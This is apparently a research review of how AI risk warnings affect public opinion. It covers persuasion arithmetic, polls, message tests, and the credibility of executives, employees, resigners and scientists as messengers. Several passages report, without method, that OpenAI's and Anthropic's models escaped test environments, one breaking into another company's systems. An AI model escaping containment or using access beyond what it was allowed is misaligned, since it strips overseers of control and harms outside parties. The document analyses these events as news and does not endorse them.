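persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₀) / (1 − y₀)

Here y₀ is the share who agree without the message and y₁ is the share who agree with it. For the pessimistic statement, the rate is 0.067 / 0.36, or about 19%. If the statement dissuaded nobody, it persuaded about one in five of the people who would not otherwise have agreed.

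Suppose a warning about AI persuaded the same share of each policy's non-supporters. It would raise support for independent safety standards from 86% to 88.6%, and an experiment with 1,000 people per group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. It would also raise the share who want to stop AI development from 30% to 43%, and the same experiment would almost certainly detect that. A researcher who asked only about safety standards would probably report that the warning had failed, while one who asked only about stopping development would probably report a large effect.

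Real rates will differ between policies. The 14% who don't support standards after years of news about AI are probably harder to persuade than average, and supporting a pause means accepting more. But the arithmetic shows that a finding of "no effect on policy support" means little unless the researchers also report how high support already was.

People who already agree can come to agree more strongly. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% beforehand to 96% afterwards, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

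That study is weak evidence of persuasion, though. Its audience was self-selected, it had no control group, and only 89 of about 180 attendees answered both surveys. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, also co-authored the paper.

The rise in the median estimate of existential risk, from 50% to 70%, also overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. The survey had no questions about specific policies, so it can't show whether the higher estimates would have increased support for one.

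Opinion can shift more on questions that force a trade-off. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, people in seven countries chose between two proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as those for the other two features, and larger still among people who saw AI as risky. A warning that makes AI seem riskier might therefore change what people would give up for safety, even if it can't increase their general approval of regulation, which was already high.

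### Worry without priority

People can fear a danger and still care more about something else. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

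That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73 listed AI, or between 5% and 6%. These figures are rough because of rounding, but voters who expect extinction seem hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. For most industries, voters in the same poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has advanced furthest. It may also be that many people who call extinction "likely" don't quite mean it.

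A week before the AP-NORC results came out, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of people preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. This doesn't contradict Jain's figures, since a voter can prefer such a candidate, other things being equal, and still vote for the opponent because of taxes or abortion.

Public support for a policy may not turn into law if people consider the issue a low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens in such cases, so it looks for messages that would get people to act. Its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation and other advocacy, campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

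Their October 2025 message test compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, using maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw every message about three times. This method avoids a common problem with ratings, where people score everything highly.

Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last overall, although 18-to-24-year-olds put existential risk fourth out of six.

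This ranking can't show whether any of the messages works. Participants had to pick one even if none of the four moved them, and there was no control group or question about policy. People are also poor judges of what would make them sign a petition. In the focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the user doubt what was real, did very badly, and without it the theme would have averaged about zero. Unlucky wording could have lowered the existential risk average in the same way.

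The strongest support for the paper's advice comes from outside the message test. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits on AI risk, then rose in August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The rise suggests that concrete, personal harm got people thinking about regulation in a way that statements about extinction had not, though searching for regulation isn't the same as supporting a law.

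### Doubts about the government

Americans want rules on AI but don't trust the institutions that would write them. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

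As in Britain, these doubts don't stop people from wanting more regulation. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

Doubt may matter more once people judge a particular law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. It used a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend on which others, and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political leaning and on whether people thought the EU's plans were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. But someone who dislikes regulation will probably call any plan too strict, so the answers about the EU's plans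 and about legal requirements may express one opinion.

Some people also doubt that anyone can stop AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

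### When feelings and policy views come apart

A message can change how people feel without changing what they want the government to do. In the climate experiment *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, American parents read either a factual report or a letter from 2050 about two possible futures, one with strong climate policies and one without.

The letters increased empathy for future generations but not support for climate policies. Readers of the letters were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to donate their 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

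One reason could be that the letters also made the good future seem less likely. A moving story about what is at stake may weaken the belief that action can work. The control group read about the same futures, so the letters might still have had more effect than no message.

Another weakness of the study is that the researchers dropped the third of participants who hadn't read about both futures, which left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If more people gave up on the letters, those who finished may have been unusually patient or interested.

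Policy views can also change when beliefs don't. In November 2024, Algan and colleagues showed Americans a distressing wildfire video, peaceful landscapes or neutral material, then asked about topics including trade, immigration and taxes. The wildfire video mainly raised anger and outrage. It increased support for trade protection, redistribution and immigration restrictions, although people's general perceptions of immigration stayed the same.

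The experiment wasn't about AI, and the paper is an incomplete draft. The video also blamed corporate greed and government corruption for the fires, and that blame could have directly influenced views on redistribution. But the result is consistent with Lerner and Keltner's findings, which suggest that anger could raise support for restricting AI without making AI seem more dangerous. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers. That increase may matter more for policy than worry among the half of the country that is concerned but not angry.

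### From opinion to petition

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether the politicians' statements would get people to act. Participants could choose no petition or one of three real ones on Change.org, which matched the pessimistic, optimistic and balanced statements. Those who chose a petition got a link to it at the end of the survey.

About 43% said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Some of the gap probably arose because signing meant leaving the survey for another website. Even so, researchers who rely on stated intentions will greatly overestimate how many people sign.

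The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement raised demand by 4.0 points but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points. The optimistic statement lowered both. The drops in willingness came from people who had no clear view of the technology beforehand. Perhaps hearing that the future is uncertain gave them a reason to wait.

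This suggests that people who warn about AI face a trade-off. Describing both its promise and its danger may persuade undecided listeners that the government should act, but make them less likely to do anything themselves. The statements were about jobs, came from politicians and included policy promises, so a scientist's balanced account of catastrophic risk might work differently. The researchers also couldn't match actual signatures to the statements, so the results show only what people intended to do.

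The results bear on a disagreement about why politicians have said so little about AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, points out that AI is much less polarised than most issues and thinks whichever party convinces the public it has the right approach could benefit. Battiston and colleagues think the silence is rational, because talking about AI shifts opinion without mobilising voters. Their data are from 2024, though, and voters may be easier to mobilise now.

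### Losing trust without losing support

A warning can lower trust in AI companies without weakening support for regulating them, because people who distrust the companies tend to show more support for slowing AI down. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who distrusted the technology also showed more support, and perceived risk was the strongest predictor. With all predictors in the same model, each standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans.

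Their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an executive's warning raises perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers trust in AI companies by 0.3. The model links each standard deviation of company trust to 0.14 less support for a slowdown, so the predicted change is

0.49 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.14 standard deviations

The loss of trust accounts for almost a third of the increase. If the warning instead made people like the companies more, as the tobacco industry's advertisements did, and raised trust by 0.3, the increase would shrink to about 0.06.

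These changes are hypothetical, and the model describes differences between people in 2023 rather than the effects of a message. The predictions also leave out a likely side effect. People who trust AI companies tend to trust the government more (a correlation of 0.50), and a warning that made listeners cynical about both would lose some support. If trust in government also fell by 0.3, the first prediction would drop from 0.14 to about 0.09.

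Trust in government may not matter even that much. In Bullock and colleagues' raw data, it had almost no relationship with support for a slowdown (−0.05). The positive link appeared only when they compared people with similar levels of trust in companies and in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation in the seven countries they studied.

Distrust of companies may affect the kind of rules people want more than whether they want any. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred required over voluntary safety reviews by 65% to 22%, and government-led over company-led standards by 62% to 24%. An executive needs public trust when she asks people to rely on her company's own commitments, but not when she asks for binding rules.

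### How long the effects last

Nearly all the experiments on AI warnings measure responses within minutes of the message. But Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy.

The effects of messages that mainly bring a subject to mind may fade faster than those of messages that teach people something new. Donald Trump's US election win and the collapse of the German government, both between the two surveys, may also have drawn attention away from the statements.

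The follow-up was too small to show that the effect had vanished. If the groups returned in their original proportions, a comparison of the pessimistic and control groups had nearly an 80% chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect half that size. Most of the effect had probably gone, but some may have remained.

Repetition might make up for the fading. Hou and colleagues note that the language people use for AI could have effects that are too small to see after one reading but build up over time. No experiment has tested this for warnings, and people who see many similar messages may get tired of them.

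Polls suggest that public opinion changes slowly even when the news is dramatic. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had barely changed by September, when 53% expected more harm. The share who wanted more regulation rose 5 points in almost a year.

Large events could move opinion much faster. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where prominent incidents have strongly affected people's views on regulation. Jain makes a similar comparison with abortion. Polls showed that Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to it, but not how much the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022, because voters hadn't yet lived with the result. Current polls on AI policy may be just as poor a guide to what the public would demand after a serious accident.

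## AI insiders who warn about the technology they build

AI insiders have warned about their own technology for years, and in 2026 their warnings reached a far larger public. Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing the same warning from a chief executive, a current employee, someone who has resigned and an outside scientist. The direct evidence is the warnings themselves, some polls and a few focus groups, so most predictions about the effect of insiders' warnings still depend on research into health and climate messages.

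### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. That month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME noted that no Meta employees signed it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led work at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems under control, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

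In October 2025, more than 50,000 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. Most were not insiders, but they included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. New Jersey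 congressman Josh Gottheimer added his support in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026), which reported more than 1,300 signatures by 4 August.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

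Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen".

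### Why one resignation reached so many people

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Leike's had 6.1 million. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had about one million in its first 48 hours. Coxon was much less senior than Hinton or Leike, so expertise can't explain the difference.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the main reason was timing. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was a few months old and data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, says the escaped models had just given people a concrete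 example, and Hubinger's quick agreement made the situation seem more serious.

Lichtenberg also considers an information cascade, in which people copy a view because many others seem to hold it. Cascades can start almost by accident and spread true claims as easily as false ones.

One post isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Views also don't measure belief, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that people found him more credible than Sharma.

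### Three warnings compared

The three most prominent warnings of 2026 covered similar dangers in very different tones.

| | "Pacing the Frontier" | Coxon's post | Amodei's September essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main danger | AI development outrunning people's ability to understand or control it | The death of everyone by the end of the decade | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption |
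| Tone | Calm | Alarmed and angry | Hopeful, then concerned |
| Who should act | The US government, with other countries | Researchers at AI companies | AI companies, with outside checks |

The July statement begins with the hope of "a dramatically better future" and never mentions death or extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, complained that this was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of disaster, it would close at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring.

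The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's vagueness was deliberate and wise, because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signatures. He may be right, but no experiment has tested whether a long list of names persuades the public more than blunt wording does. Cautious wording can also make a danger seem smaller, as it did in the alcohol experiment.

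A joint statement also doesn't show how each signer feels. The copy of the signer list that akrolsmir (2026) made, in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes comments from 70 of the first 1,134 signers. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of any path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to aim to build things smarter than humans when nobody knows how to control them. But Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely.

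Coxon also signed the July statement. He signed that calm text and wrote his own alarmed one six weeks apart, so the tone of a joint warning can be a poor guide to what an individual signer thinks.

Amodei has written more openly about tone than most executives. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. He was similarly cautious about risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he wanted to avoid "doomerism", which he defined partly as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 had put people off with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and had made a backlash inevitable.

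Even so, his September essay begins with AI's benefits before turning to its risks. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, that his father died of a disease doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer.

The family history in this opening gives him a non-financial reason to want AI, and may make his call to slow down look like a sacrifice. But the promise of cures could also sound like a sales pitch, and Engagious's focus groups disbelieved similar claims. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

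Coxon wrote that many executives choose phrases for the press that "sound sensible" but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. People who believe these accounts have less reason to be reassured by a calm executive, because they will suspect that she is hiding her alarm.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

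Critics say AI companies use warnings to raise money and win favourable rules. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, calling AI dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors but frightens consumers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

A September edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains why nearly anything AI companies claim sounds suspicious. Many people doubt the companies' claim that today's AI will transform their lives because of their own experience with chatbots. And when the companies say future AI could be far more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it.

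Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises an objection that holds even if everyone involved is sincere. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A general slowdown could also help whichever company is ahead when it begins. A reader could therefore accept everything Amodei writes about the danger and still want somebody else to set the pace.

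Amodei has acknowledged the conflict. In his January essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it, and he admitted it was awkward for the head of an AI company to list such companies among the risks. In September he noted that people had accused Anthropic of hype, doomerism and regulatory capture, which means bending rules in a company's own favour. His answer, that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", is hard for readers to check.

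One better defense of the warnings is that insiders sound just as worried in private. Axios's reporters had talked with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly spooked. This makes a coordinated marketing stunt less likely, but it doesn't show that the insiders are right. *Behind the Curtain* describes Anthropic employees who watch AI improve all day and then spend their evenings discussing it with fellow enthusiasts. People in that position could all sincerely hold the same mistaken view.

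Defenders can also point out that frightening customers is a strange way to sell a product, and that much of the industry doesn't do it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has complained that Americans' low trust in AI helps China win on innovation. The researcher Andrew Trask estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the July statement by the evening it appeared, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, conspicuously missing.

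But this pattern also fits the critics' view. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so warnings may suit its brand better than its rivals'. It may also hire more people who were already worried.

The most convincing reply is that some warnings cost the messenger something:

- **Coxon's shares.** He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing more to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has not given up all his interest in the industry. But if his warning led to strict rules, those shares would probably lose value.
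- **Public opinion.** Only 26% of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll earlier in 2026, and several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI. Every warning adds to that danger for them.
- **Lost time.** After its models escaped, OpenAI paused its own training, Altman told reporters, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
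- **Legal risk.** Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned this obstacle when she signed the July statement.

By the same test, signing "Pacing the Frontier" carried fairly little risk for most signers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ about three quarters of the first 1,134 signers. Both companies endorsed the text, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Still, 267 of the 1,134 stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared consequences at work or unwanted attention. Because the employers were involved, the signatures are not 1,300 independent pieces of evidence.

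### What the polls found

About half of US adults think that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Clearly fewer, 26%, think the leaders are marketing their products. These figures come from an online poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for *Politico* on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and they are the best evidence on how the public judges insiders' motives.

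The question covered reporting bias but not knowledge bias, so someone could answer that Amodei means every word and also think he is wrong.

People can also worry about AI without believing the leaders. In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those groups total 63%, while about 50% thought the leaders were sincere, so at least one adult in eight saw a moderate or greater risk without believing the leaders were sincere.

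Trust in the same leaders is far lower. Quinnipiac University found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. If the two polls are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans think that AI leaders sincerely believe their warnings but don't trust those leaders. The comparison is rough because the polls were about two weeks apart, and one was about leaders who warn while the other was about leaders in general.

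People may think that AI executives honestly fear the technology and are building it anyway, which is a good reason to distrust them.

Warning about AI doesn't seem to have earned Amodei much trust among young adults. In the survey by CNBC and Generation Lab, 24% of 18-to-34-year-olds trusted him to act responsibly on AI, compared with 35% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, 31% for Altman, 30% for Musk and 29% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). But Amodei is less famous than the others, and people who had never heard of him may have said they didn't trust him. CNBC published the results in August, before he called for a slowdown.

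Most of the same young adults wanted someone other than the companies to make the rules. Four in ten chose the federal government and 36% chose an independent expert body, while 8% wanted no regulation.

Political differences were smaller than the quarrel between Trump and the AI leaders would suggest. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. They disagreed more about what to do. Among Trump voters, 40% wanted to continue building powerful AI because of its benefits, compared with 28% of Harris voters.

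Landymore concludes that the public largely believes what AI leaders are saying. The figures show agreement, but not what caused it. The poll began five days after Coxon's post and one day after Amodei's essay, at the height of the news coverage. Without an August poll that asked the same question, there is no way to tell how much the warnings changed opinion.

### Replacing the executives with an incident

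Engagious's focus groups are still the closest thing to a test of executives as messengers. They found the story of the escaped OpenAI models more persuasive than warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. In July 2026, when the script relied on the three men, liberals were fairly convinced and conservatives were not. In August, when the script presented a real case, participants no longer dismissed such dangers as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

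This may help explain the small partisan gap in the *Politico* poll. Conservatives may not need much persuading that AI is dangerous, but they seem to need a better reason than an executive's word.

Engagious changed other wording between the rounds, and news about AI kept coming out during that time. It did not publish the size of its groups or their scores, and focus groups are normally small.

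Novelty may have mattered too. Most participants had not heard of the incident, while warnings from Musk and Altman were probably familiar. The story may persuade fewer people now that newspapers have covered it for months. A fair test would compare a new incident with a new warning from an executive.

Engagious also found that participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and stronger controls on chip exports. A better messenger may therefore make people more worried without raising their support for such policies much.

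### Four kinds of messenger

The table shows what the research predicts for different messengers. "Tested" means researchers have run a controlled experiment on messages about AI. "Partly tested" means the evidence comes from another subject or from AI studies without random assignment.

| Messenger | Prediction | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives | Their warnings persuade conservatives less than a real incident does | Partly tested (focus groups) |
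| Chief executives | They lose less credibility if they explain why they keep building AI | Partly tested (two-sided messages) |
| Chief executives | They lose trust if they sound excited about AI while warning about it | Untested |
| Serving staff | Their agreement makes a colleague's warning more believable | Untested |
| Serving staff | Staying in the job harms their credibility more than it harms support for their policies | Partly tested (climate) |
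| People who resigned | Giving up money makes their warning more believable | Partly tested (speakers who argue against their interest) |
| People who resigned | Some listeners still think the industry has distorted their judgment | Partly tested (the mayoral speech) |
| Outside scientists | They change views about as much as journalists do | Tested (AI's energy use only) |
| Outside scientists | Sounding upset does little harm to their message | Partly tested (climate) |

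#### Chief executives

Of the insiders who warn about AI, chief executives have the most obvious reason to exaggerate and the most obvious contradiction to explain, because they run the companies building it. Amodei argues that if careful companies stopped, the world would lose AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. An explanation like this should limit the damage to trust, but it will do little to persuade listeners who think the race exists because companies like his take part in it.

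Executives do have an advantage on efficacy, because they can promise to do something and then do it. Amodei offered outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check Anthropic's safety practices and asked other companies to follow, and Altman committed OpenAI to something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He also rejected the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice, arguing that the size of the danger depends on what people choose to do.

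That is close to what climate researchers call constructive hope. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought Amodei's January essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. Ordinary readers may disagree if the remedies depend on trusting the company that proposes them.

Politicians may be more receptive than voters to insiders' warnings. When Gottheimer called for mandatory rules, he cited the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the "serious warnings from the people building them." He may have wanted such rules already and found the warnings useful. An insider's warning can help a politician argue for a policy even if it convinces nobody new.

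#### Serving staff

Employees who speak up while keeping their jobs are harder to classify. The company pays them, but they usually don't speak for it and can embarrass it. When Hubinger agreed with Coxon, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. That statement partly helps and partly hurts his employer. If people judge him as they judged witnesses who disclosed their own weaknesses, admitting the lack of a plan should make him more credible.

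Agreement from colleagues may also protect the credibility of someone who has resigned. A company could dismiss one former employee as bitter or ill informed, but that is harder when the head of a safety team says he is right. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". However, agreement among colleagues does little to counter the suspicion that they all share the same slanted view.

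The greater danger for current employees is that their warnings will make people angry. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the responses from people still at the company more shocking than Coxon's resignation, and he read their statements as a threat. An insider may say "this could kill everyone" as a warning, but listeners who know that the insider's company is building the technology can easily hear "we might kill you".

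Newport is one commentator, and nobody has measured how common his reaction is. If it is common, current employees who warn about AI may increase support for restricting their employers by making people angry with them. The research on anger suggests these listeners might not come to see AI itself as riskier.

#### People who resigned

Coxon comes closest to the messenger who loses something by warning. He gave up his job and unvested shares after four months, and resigning removed most of the contradiction between his words and his conduct. In principle, this should make him the most believable of the insiders, though he gave up less than a founder would by leaving. The sacrifice can only add to his credibility if people know about it, and he did not mention it in his widely quoted post. Axios reported it a day later.

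He is weaker on efficacy and evidence. Forlini complains that he named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who should step aside, and that he produced no documents. His main appeal was to other AI researchers, whom he asked to consider calling for different conditions. Because this appeal asks nothing of the public, it should cause little reactance, but it also doesn't tell them what they can do.

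However, other people can supply the remedy that a messenger leaves out. Within two days, social media users were urging each other to call their legislators, and members of Congress were promoting rules that included a "kill switch" for AI. Someone who saw the post alongside these proposals received both a warning and a remedy. An experiment that showed people only the post would not capture this effect.

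Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would make it do so in the future. The concession makes him look honest, but it seems to conflict with the claim in his post that neither company was acting responsibly. His critics could use it to argue that he resigned over a prediction rather than anything he had witnessed.

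#### Outside scientists

University scientists who have never worked for an AI company are the least open to the charge that their warnings are marketing, and they face no contradiction between warning about AI and building it. Hinton is a mixed case, since he learned much of what he knows at Google and then left to speak freely.

Outside scientists are at a disadvantage because they know less about the newest systems. Insiders work with models weeks before the public sees them and see early data on later ones months ahead. A scientist who relies on published research can explain why AI might become uncontrollable but can't report how an unreleased model behaved. The experiment on AI's energy use doesn't show whether this matters, because anyone could look up the facts it used.

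Scientists may have more to offer when they explain which remedies have worked before. One signer of the July statement, Ullas Gargi of Meta, compared AI with the damage that chemicals from air conditioning did to the ozone layer, which countries dealt with by treaty. The comparison gives people a reason to think international rules can work. It would probably be more persuasive coming from an atmospheric chemist than from an engineer at a company an AI treaty would bind.

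Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could have both a scientist's independence and an insider's knowledge. Amodei's proposal would create this role, but if the companies choose and pay the evaluators, the public may come to see them as insiders too.
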